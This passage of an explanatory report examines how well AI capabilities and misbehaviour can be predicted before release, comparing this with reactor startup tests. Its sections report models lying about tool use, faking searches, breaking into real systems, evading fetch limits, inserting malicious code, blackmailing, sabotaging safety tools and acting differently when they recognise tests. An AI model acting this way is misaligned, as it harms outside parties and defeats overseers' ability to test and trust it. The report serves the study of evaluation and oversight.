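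The researchers tested the curve on later models, but only at amounts of compute that earlier models had already used. The curve also describes the best results across many models, so it cannot predict where one new model will fall. Including compute improved the predictions less than one might expect. A flat limit that ignored compute had an average coverage error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the fitted curve.

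Reinforcement learning has scaling laws of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate, R₀ its starting value and A its ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For a model with 8 billion parameters, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and extrapolated it to 100,000. Results on 1,000 maths problems held back from training followed the prediction closely.

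Those problems came from the same collection as the training problems, and the extrapolation only doubled the compute. The fitted ceiling also depended on the method, rising from 52% to 61% when the researchers used higher numerical precision in the model's final layer. A law fitted before that change would have predicted the old method's results correctly but would have been badly off for the improved method.

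*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this S-shaped law with one in which the pass rate rises by the same amount every time compute doubles. Both fitted the data almost perfectly, and both extrapolated reliably to about twice the compute in maths, with more variation in coding and planning. But their predictions diverge widely as compute grows further. For example, if the pass rate is 45% at 10,000 GPU-hours and 50% at 20,000, an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 60% predicts 54% at 40,000, while the other law predicts 55%. At 320,000 GPU-hours, the predictions are 59% and 70%. Because both laws fit the existing data, someone would have to train that far to find out which is right.

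Longer extrapolations have worked in simpler settings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate predictions over a hundredfold range of compute in two computer games, Starpilot and Craftax. Elo, a rating that compares players with one another, was much more predictable than the average game score. But performance in a game with fixed rules is easier to predict than performance across the range of work people give a language model.

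### From similar models to a new frontier model

These studies differ most in how much the predictor already had in common with its target:

| Study | What the prediction was based on | How far ahead it went | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, coding | Smaller models trained in a similar way | 1,000 times the compute | Accurate for most groups of problems |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Smaller models trained with the same method | Up to 6.7 times | Average error of 2.0 points |
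| Schaeffer and colleagues | Cheaper models in the same family | About 100 times | About 10% error in −ln(pass rate) |
| Hu and colleagues | The first 20% of the same run | The remaining 80% | Average error of 1.99 points |
| Khatri and colleagues | The first half of the same run | Twice the compute | Close match |
| Zhang and colleagues | Earlier models with similar compute | Later releases, but no more compute | Coverage within 2 points on four of six tasks |

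Most of the precise results come from models in the same family or from different points in a single training run. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the formula-based laws had about four times as much error on new model families as on repeat runs of familiar ones. NeuNeu performed better on new families, but it was tested only on models with up to 12 billion parameters. A new frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, may combine more compute, new data and a new training method, so it can differ from earlier models in several ways at once.

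Public forecasts are a more direct test of frontier prediction. In a survey by AI Digest, 421 people forecast the best results that any AI system would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the outcomes:

| Benchmark | Score at the start (after OpenAI's o3 model) | Median forecast | Outcome | Outcome minus forecast |
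|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human baseline = 1) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2.0% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |

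The forecasters did well overall. On Cybench and OSWorld, assuming no change would have been off by almost 50 points. On SWE-Bench Verified, though, repeating o3's score would have been off by 9 points, hardly worse than the median forecaster's error of 7 points.

The record is far too short to support a tolerance. Across the four percentage scores, outcomes averaged 6.6 points above the forecasts, with a standard deviation of 12 points. With four cases, the two-sided 95/95 multiplier is about 6.4, which gives a limit of ±77 points, so almost any score would pass. These errors also don't apply directly to a single company's next model, since the survey asked about the best result from anyone.

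Forecasts of dangerous capabilities were harder to judge. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high in 2025, which it did. Epoch AI reads this as an underestimate, partly because forecasters had doubted that models could help non-experts much. But 30% events happen fairly often, so one case is weak evidence of poor judgement.

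Extrapolating a long trend can also fail quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a software task a model can complete half the time, with length given in human working time. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast made in January 2026, when the record was about five hours and had been doubling a little less than twice a year. That trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecaster raised the estimate to 24 hours to allow for faster recent progress, but wrote a month later that it was too low.

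*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* records forecasts for a stricter version of the measure, which requires success 80% of the time. In spring 2026, experts predicted that it would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year, and forecasters with strong track records predicted 3.5. METR added Anthropic's Mythos model to its results before the survey closed, so the starting point changed while people were still making their forecasts.

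### Did anyone foresee the rise in the Remote Labor Index?

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is judged at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the index and reported a score of 2.5% for the best agent. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

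Some people did consider such a rise likely enough to bet on. Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score by Dec 31, 2026?* is a prediction market that uses play money. Its question matches one in a survey that AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to answer by 25 January. In early February, the market's probabilities were:

| Best score by the end of 2026 | Probability |
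|---|---|
| Below 10% | 6% |
| 10–20% | 20% |
| 20–30% | 24% |
| 30–40% | 18% |
| 40–50% | 11% |
| 50% or more | 22% |

The traders' median forecast was about 30%, and they gave roughly a one-in-three chance to a score of 40% or more. Anthropic's result is higher than they expected but well within what they considered possible. The market will settle using figures from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, which run the index, so the final score could differ from Anthropic's.

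This was a reasonable forecast, but it would be nearly useless for checking a model because the middle 80% of the market's probability runs from about 12% to 68%. A model could score half or one and a half times what its developers should have expected and still fall within that range.

Other models' scores would not have narrowed the range enough. Anthropic's table gives about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A prediction for Fable 5.2 based on either score would have been wrong by 20 points. Anthropic may have had a better internal forecast, but an outsider would need to see it, with its date and expected error, to count it as evidence.

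### Accuracy, commitment and past cases

Of the three conditions that concern the prediction and measurement themselves, accurate measurement is the easiest for AI to meet. SWE-Bench Verified has 500 problems, so a score of 81% has a standard error of about 1.8 points from the choice of problems, which is small enough to detect a prediction that is off by 10 points. The testing procedure can add further error. Epoch AI first recorded the 2025 OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, a change half as large as the final forecasting error. The RE-Bench result covered only five of the seven tasks, and the newest models from two companies had not been tested. Developers need to specify such details when they make the prediction, as reactor engineers specify the rod positions.

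Few of the predictions were made before the results existed. Krajewski, Schaeffer, Hu and their co-workers tested their methods on existing results that they had held back. This is a sound test, but it is easier than predicting an unknown result because researchers can choose which formulas and tests to report after seeing how they perform. OpenAI registered its GPT-4 predictions before training ended, and the public forecasters committed to theirs months ahead. Neither OpenAI nor the forecasters set a tolerance beyond which a miss had to be investigated.

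The lack of similar past cases is the hardest problem to fix. Researchers can train hundreds of small models and measure the errors in their predictions well, but those errors may not apply to a model trained with far more compute and a different method. Frontier developers release too few comparable models to build a record of prediction errors quickly. Benchmarks also need replacing, because one that is almost impossible one year can be too easy a few years later, and each replacement starts without such a record. Krško's engineers, by contrast, compared the same quantity, boron concentration, over 32 cycles.

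## How well can an AI model's behaviour in use be predicted?

The scores in the previous section measure what a model can do when it attempts a set task, which may differ from what it does in use. A model that could explain how to make a nerve agent may refuse almost everyone who asks and still tell one person in a million. Another may be able to search the web but answer from memory and imply that it searched. Behaviour is harder to predict than scores because the worst failures can be too rare to appear in a test, and because a model may act differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

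### What a clean test proves

Models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer a thousand times and a harmful one the next. Suppose testers run 10,000 trials that represent how people will use the model, and none fails. The highest failure rate p consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, comes from the same formula as for the 400 startups without a fault:

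(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0003

A rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Larger tests lower the limit only in proportion to their size:

| Trials without a failure | Highest consistent failure rate | Possible failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

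Jones, Tong and colleagues note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that evaluations typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. Developers cannot close that gap by running more tests.

Testers also have to notice a failure when it happens. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but that search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

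Four in 481 million is misleading as a general failure rate, because a failure rate applies only to the mix of situations that produced it. A model can break into a real system only if it has a route to one, and the first stage of the scan flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access.

### Forecasting failures before they appear

Testers can learn more from each trial by measuring how close the model came to failing. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that got one safe answer may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. Testers can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without sampling a million answers.

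Much of the risk comes from the few most dangerous queries, and a larger set of queries will include worse ones. The method extrapolates how the danger of the worst query grows. Each query first gets a score, which rises with its elicitation probability p:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, shows that the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns for a wide range of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, under which the highest scores fall on a straight line:

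ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n queries, the worst should be about as dangerous as the top 1/n of all possible queries, so setting the share to 1/n gives the forecast:

−ln(p of the worst query) = K × n^(−c), where c = −1/a and K = e^(b/a)

This has the same form as OpenAI's law for GPT-4's coding scores, with the number of queries in place of compute.

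Suppose testers try 1,000 queries. The most dangerous has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the tenth most dangerous has one of 1 in a million. In this simplified case, two points define the line, and each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by two-thirds:

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance that it produces a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
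| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 1 in 15 |

A test in which every answer was safe can therefore still indicate a risk of harmful answers at a larger scale. That risk can be high even when no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer. If users send 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

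To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They treated between 100 and 1,000 queries as the test and tens of thousands of others as later use. In a separate experiment they wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job. They then measured how often each prompt led the model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. The comparison was a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous:

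| Forecast | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of the worst misuse query | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of misuse queries above a danger threshold | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | Factor of 20 | Factor of 330 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | Factor of 11 | Factor of 13,000 |

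The extreme-value method is clearly better, but its average error, a factor of 50, is large. Across all settings, 72% of its forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten. For the average to be that high, the other 28% must typically have missed by a factor of more than 1,000. The method did better with more data, and 86% of its forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. Many of the probabilities were so small that even an error by a huge factor made little practical difference.

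The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate makes the model look safer than it is. The extreme-value method underestimated the worst query's danger 34% of the time, and the log-normal method did so 72% of the time.

Jones and colleagues also tried a more realistic measure on a smaller scale. They sampled at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce useful instructions more than half the time. That is accurate enough to decide where to investigate further, but the forecasts have no uncertainty estimates, so a developer could not yet use them to set a tolerance.

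Like a 95/95 limit, the method covers only further cases of the same kind. Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, but real attackers change their approach when one fails, and users put new models to new uses. The tests also extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, far less than the step from a few thousand queries to billions.

### Replaying real conversations

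OpenAI has tried to make the test resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take users' conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and delete everything after a user message. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and a grading model checks it for known kinds of misbehaviour. The rate of misbehaviour in these replies is the forecast for the model after release. Once the model is released, the researchers apply the same grader to real conversations with it and compare the rates.

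This is closer to a reactor startup test than anything in the previous section, because it predicts a measurable quantity for a specific new model and then measures it. Across four releases in the GPT-5 series, the researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, of which these six show the range of results, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
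|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Showing awareness of evaluation | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, but they increased. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the predicted rate.

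Williams and colleagues emphasise that the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a type of prohibited content became at least 1.5 times more or less common. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got 7 of the 13 right. But nobody knows before release which rates will change that much. When the smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16.

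Comparing the simulation with a forecast of no change is a more demanding test. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than GPT-5.2's rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The reported correlation of 0.91 between forecasts and outcomes over three releases is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of just under 0.9 for both the simulation and the no-change forecast. The simulation did help where behaviour changed substantially, and was closer than GPT-5.2's rate in 8 of those 11 categories.

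The real rates averaged about 1.5 times the forecasts. A 95/95 tolerance based on the 20 errors would run from about a sixth of the forecast to 13 times it, whereas the boron tolerances at Surry and Krško are only a few per cent of the predicted value. Calculator hacking accounts for more than half of the scatter. Excluding it would narrow the range to between a third of the forecast and five times it, but there would be no good reason to exclude it.

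The team recorded its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release it improved the simulation and filed revised forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. It later corrected two mistakes in the baselines. None of the three versions showed a statistically convincing advantage over assuming no change, so the revisions did not alter the overall result. Publishing all three is good practice, and few of the capability studies offer anything comparable.

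The researchers also traced the errors by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced its real rates. It often didn't, so much of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the model's tools responded. They estimate that with a perfect simulated environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect a difference in the software that generated the replies and have since fixed it. The next prediction will test this explanation better than the one that prompted it, as with Engel and Prince's corrections at Oak Ridge.

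Prediction is also limited because the rate of misbehaviour changes while a model is in use. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's time in use than between one model and the next. OpenAI changes system prompts after release, and users change what they ask. A reactor's boron concentration also changes over a cycle, but the design code predicts the change.

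### New failures and agents

A forecast of known misbehaviour does not cover new kinds, so Williams and colleagues also search the simulated replies for problems they were not tracking. This search would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release, but they ran it only afterwards. They found no new kind of misbehaviour in a sample of about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4. Assuming that the search detects anything that occurs at least ten times, this rules out new problems more common than about 3 in 100,000. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have only a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations.

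Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Old chats contain little work by agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, and the errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents.

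Agents are difficult to simulate even with private data. If the unreleased model could act on live systems, it could cause the damage that the test should predict, so OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' responses. With only basic information, this simulator fooled a judge model 11.6% of the time. The rate was 49.5% when the simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code, records of past tool use and read-only access to network services. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell the difference. The researchers tuned both the simulator and the judge for this test, so the result may not carry over fully to new tasks.

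### Surprises from training and use

Some changes in behaviour would have been hard to predict from any earlier model. In *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject changes a model's behaviour far outside that subject. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) models on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The models then showed broadly misaligned behaviour, at a rate of about 20% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

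Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. Someone reasoning from the training data would have expected the model to write bad code, with little other change in its behaviour.

Something similar can happen without deliberately bad examples. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 Anthropic experiment with a model trained on real coding environments used in developing Claude. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to.

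These results cast more doubt on predictions made before training than on those made before release. Testers can find emergent misalignment without foreseeing it, because a misalignment rate of 20% would show up in a few dozen varied questions after training. Changes that appear only in situations the testers have not thought of are harder to find.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several such cases on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on what it could fetch. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case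 Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and recalled seeing someone who matched a description.

Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world impact, and they don't provide a failure rate. Replayed chats would miss such cases because each required a live website with a form to submit or a restriction to get around, which a tester would have had to think of including. The engineers who reviewed reactor faults could also leave faults off their list, but they could partly rely on measurements that respond to unlisted faults. A misbehaviour rate measured on ordinary chats has no comparable link to what an agent does on a police website.

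Fixing known failures doesn't solve this either. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports substantial progress on tests in which earlier models resorted to blackmail, but it also describes new failures, including agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript.

### Does one version predict the next?

Failure rates can differ sharply between Claude models. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, gives a total failure rate of 0.8% for Mythos Preview in one test, down from 25.0% for Opus 4.5. Using the older model's rate to predict the newer one's would have given a figure about 30 times too high. In another test, where the testers wrote the beginning of the model's response, Mythos Preview took destructive actions 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6. The apparent size of the improvement therefore depends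 heavily on both the test and the models compared.

Developers try to remove bad behaviour between versions, so an old version's failure rates are likely to be least predictive for the failures developers have worked hardest to fix. Reactor engineers can use a design code to calculate the effect of changes to a core, but no comparable calculation predicts how a change in training will affect a model's failure rate.

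Even so, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in new ones. It also lists as a limitation that models' capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Relying on earlier models resembles the ISO standard's assumption that a core stays within past experience, but users of the standard can check enrichment, absorbers and fuel design. AI developers have no agreed list of properties that would make a new model similar enough to an old one.

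A newer version could also improve more in tests than in use. After an incident with Claude Mythos 5 during British government testing, Anthropic and the testers agreed that it was the most aggressive model they had examined. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models recognised the evaluation. Better training should also reduce misbehaviour in use, whereas test awareness might reduce it only during tests.

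### When the model recognises the test

Test awareness threatens the sixth condition for a useful check, that the object behaves in the test as it will in use. Suppose a model passes all of 1,000 trials but suspects a test in 96% of them. The usual calculation puts the failure rate at no more than 0.3%. But if the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, only the other 40 trials are evidence about ordinary use, and 40 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 7%. The 7% figure also assumes that those 40 trials are typical of real use and that the model's reasoning reveals every suspicion.

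Testers may find it harder to rely on a model's reasoning in future. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

A model that often suspects it is being tested may not behave differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a more specific measure from Anthropic. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each test transcript, and a judging model rates whether awareness of the test shaped an actual choice. The judging model found that it did in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the choices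 changed, or even in which direction. The objection is serious because an evaluator cannot correct for a bias without knowing its direction.

Suspecting a test can make a model more reckless as well as better behaved. In the Mythos 5 incident, AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one, it tried to insert malicious code into software maintained by a real developer.

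AISI's researchers then repeated the situation in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning suggests that it thought nothing was real. That seems right, since a model that mistakes a real situation for a test may do harm.

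Replaying real conversations is the best way so far to make tests harder for a model to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it identified 99–100% of those from conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The conventional tests often contained obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py.

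Ordinary conversations rarely give a model the chance to do something catastrophic. Testers can stage such a chance, but the staging reveals that it is a test. The most believable tests therefore cover mainly common, minor failures, and most evidence about the worst failures comes from tests that a model can recognise. Reactor engineers have a similar problem because startup tests are much milder than a rod ejection accident, and they use physics to extrapolate from one to the other.

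### Could interpretability supply a causal model?

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from the activity inside its network. If they could identify what causes a harmful action, developers might be able to calculate how a model would behave in conditions they can't test, as the design code calculates how hot fuel will behave.

Some evidence suggests that this could work. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* reports that Anthropic's researchers found what they call a "desperation" signal in an unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The signal rose under pressure and made blackmail and cheating more likely. Longterm Wiki summarises another experiment, in which researchers altered a model's internal activity. The model had mentioned being in a test about 80% of the time, and the change reduced this to between 0 and 40%. Misaligned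 behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%.

The second result is especially useful because it quantifies the effect of test awareness, a figure cheema found missing for Mythos 5.2. It suggests that the original score of 0% was too favourable. But changing a network's internal activity may disturb more than the intended trait, so some of the added misbehaviour could be a side effect.

The case against relying on interpretability is that these findings are still far from a predictive model. Knowing that desperation makes blackmail more likely is like knowing that hotter fuel lowers reactivity without knowing how much it falls per degree. A developer would also need to know how strong the desperation signal becomes in real use, what else affects the model's choice, and whether the signal has the same effect in the next version.

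Missing causes are also harder to detect in an AI model than in a reactor calculation. A design code has to account for every neutron gained and lost, so a missing process tends to cause a mismatch somewhere. A list of signals that researchers have found in a network has no total to match, so it could omit a cause of misbehaviour without producing a mismatch. AI predictions are therefore far from meeting Oliver and colleagues' requirement that an extrapolation rest on highly reliable theory.

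Interpretability can still be useful without meeting that requirement. A signal for test awareness or desperation could identify the tests whose results are least likely to hold in use, much as knowledge of the warming damper does in Oliver and colleagues' example. Researchers could check whether they understand more than this by predicting how often a model will misbehave at an untried signal strength and then measuring the rate.

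## How would such a check work for AI, and how close is current practice?

In a startup test, engineers record a prediction before they measure, state how far off it may be, and must act if the result falls outside that range. AI companies do parts of this, and EU rules require other parts, but no company or regulator has yet combined them. Most current frameworks instead use limit tests, which check whether a model has become too dangerous.

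### Thresholds are limits

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risk, sets thresholds for several kinds of capability. A model crosses one of them if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. The company plans stronger protections for models that cross a threshold. The policy does not require anyone to predict a model's scores in writing before testing it. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate.

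Other companies' frameworks follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability that could cause severe harm, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies capability levels at which a model would need extra safeguards. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of Google's framework, finds that it still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

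A limit and a forecast can give opposite verdicts on the same result. Suppose a developer treats 50% on a test of weapons-related knowledge as the limit, and its forecasts are usually right to within 10 points:

| Forecast | Result | Limit of 50% | Forecast ±10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33% | Pass | Pass |
| 20% | 42% | Pass | Miss: stronger than expected |
| 65% | 35% | Pass | Miss: weaker than expected |
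| 60% | 62% | Fail | Pass |

In the last case, the developer understands the model well, but the model is still too dangerous to release without more protection. In the second, the model is within the limit, but the developer no longer has good grounds for predicting how close the next model will come to it. The third is the most worrying because the model may be able to do much better than it did on the test, yet it would pass if tested only against the limit.

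OpenAI applied a limit of this kind in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a few days of tests on Astra, a then-unreleased OpenAI model, showed significant advances in cybersecurity. The company concluded that it could not rule out "critical" capabilities. It needed only the results and expert judgement for this. A forecast would instead have shown whether the results should have surprised the company.

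Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closer to a comparison with a forecast. One way to cross it is for AI progress to run at double the expected rate and double the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research. There must also be a plausible case that automation caused much of the increase. In the policy's example, a normal year of progress triples both computing power and algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold gain, so two years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain.

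The verdict therefore depends heavily on the expected rate. If the company expected a ninefold gain in a year, double the rate would be 81-fold, and a real gain of 40-fold would fall well short. If it had expected a sixfold gain, double the rate would be 36-fold, and the same 40-fold gain would count as a dramatic acceleration. The policy gives the ninefold figure only as an illustration and sets no official one. Anthropic has revised this threshold twice in 2026 and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

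Earlier versions of the policy were more specific. Until October 2024, Anthropic specified its evaluations in advance and kept a sixfold buffer between current models and the danger level. Its best tests were changing too often, so it then replaced the fixed tests with a general argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect results, because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to justify a precise figure. That admission was reasonable, but if an informal estimate has no stated error, later results can't clearly show that it was wrong.

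### What the EU Code asks for

The European Commission's Code of Practice gives companies a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers providers of the most advanced models and contains more of the parts needed for such a check than any company framework does.

A company that signs the Code must define measurable risk tiers and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It must finalise the document containing these estimates at least two weeks before releasing the model and send it to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Every later version needs a number, a date and a list of changes. These estimates are forecasts with stated uncertainty, but they predict a date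 rather than a test result.

The Code also requires companies to include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which is similar to how reactor engineers use past errors. But a company can meet this requirement with a qualitative judgement, since the Code accepts risk estimates such as "moderate".

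If the risk is unacceptable, the company must not proceed until it has dealt with the problem, and it may have to restrict or withdraw the model. A missed forecast does not automatically have these effects. However, the Code requires each company to list the foreseeable conditions under which its safety case would no longer hold, and to update its report if one of them occurs. A company could list "a score more than 10 points from the forecast" as such a condition, and it would then have to update its report after a miss that large.

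Here is how the main examples so far compare:

| Practice | Number fixed before the result? | Error stated? | Does a miss stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 predictions | Yes, for loss and coding | No tolerance | No |
| OpenAI's replay of real conversations | Yes, for misbehaviour rates | Measured afterwards | No, because the outcome comes after release |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | No, though one threshold refers to an expected rate | No | Only if the model crosses a threshold |
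| EU Code | Yes, for dates of reaching risk tiers | Yes | Only if the risk is unacceptable |

Regulators are working on the forecasting part. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting where the Commission and the companies discussed combining their estimates into an industry-wide view. At the next meeting, in July 2026, the AI Office discussed using data on models' behaviour in real use alongside pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Comparing the two would show how well the tests had predicted behaviour.

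### A prediction record for one model

Suppose a developer has made predictions for eight earlier models in the same family and recorded the errors. For the ninth, it draws up a prediction record that lists each predicted value, its error and the tolerance. The record covers four quantities, including the loss on unseen code, the share of 500 software problems that the model solves, and how often the model lies about using its tools.

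The fourth concerns the monitor, a second AI system that reads an agent's work and flags anything suspicious for a person to review. Testers tell a copy of the new model to slip a harmful change into its work, repeat this 400 times, and count how many attempts the monitor flags. The record also sets the share of ordinary work that the monitor may flag, because a monitor that flagged everything would catch every attempt but be useless.

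If the errors follow a normal distribution, the range that should contain the next result 95% of the time is:

tolerance = t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

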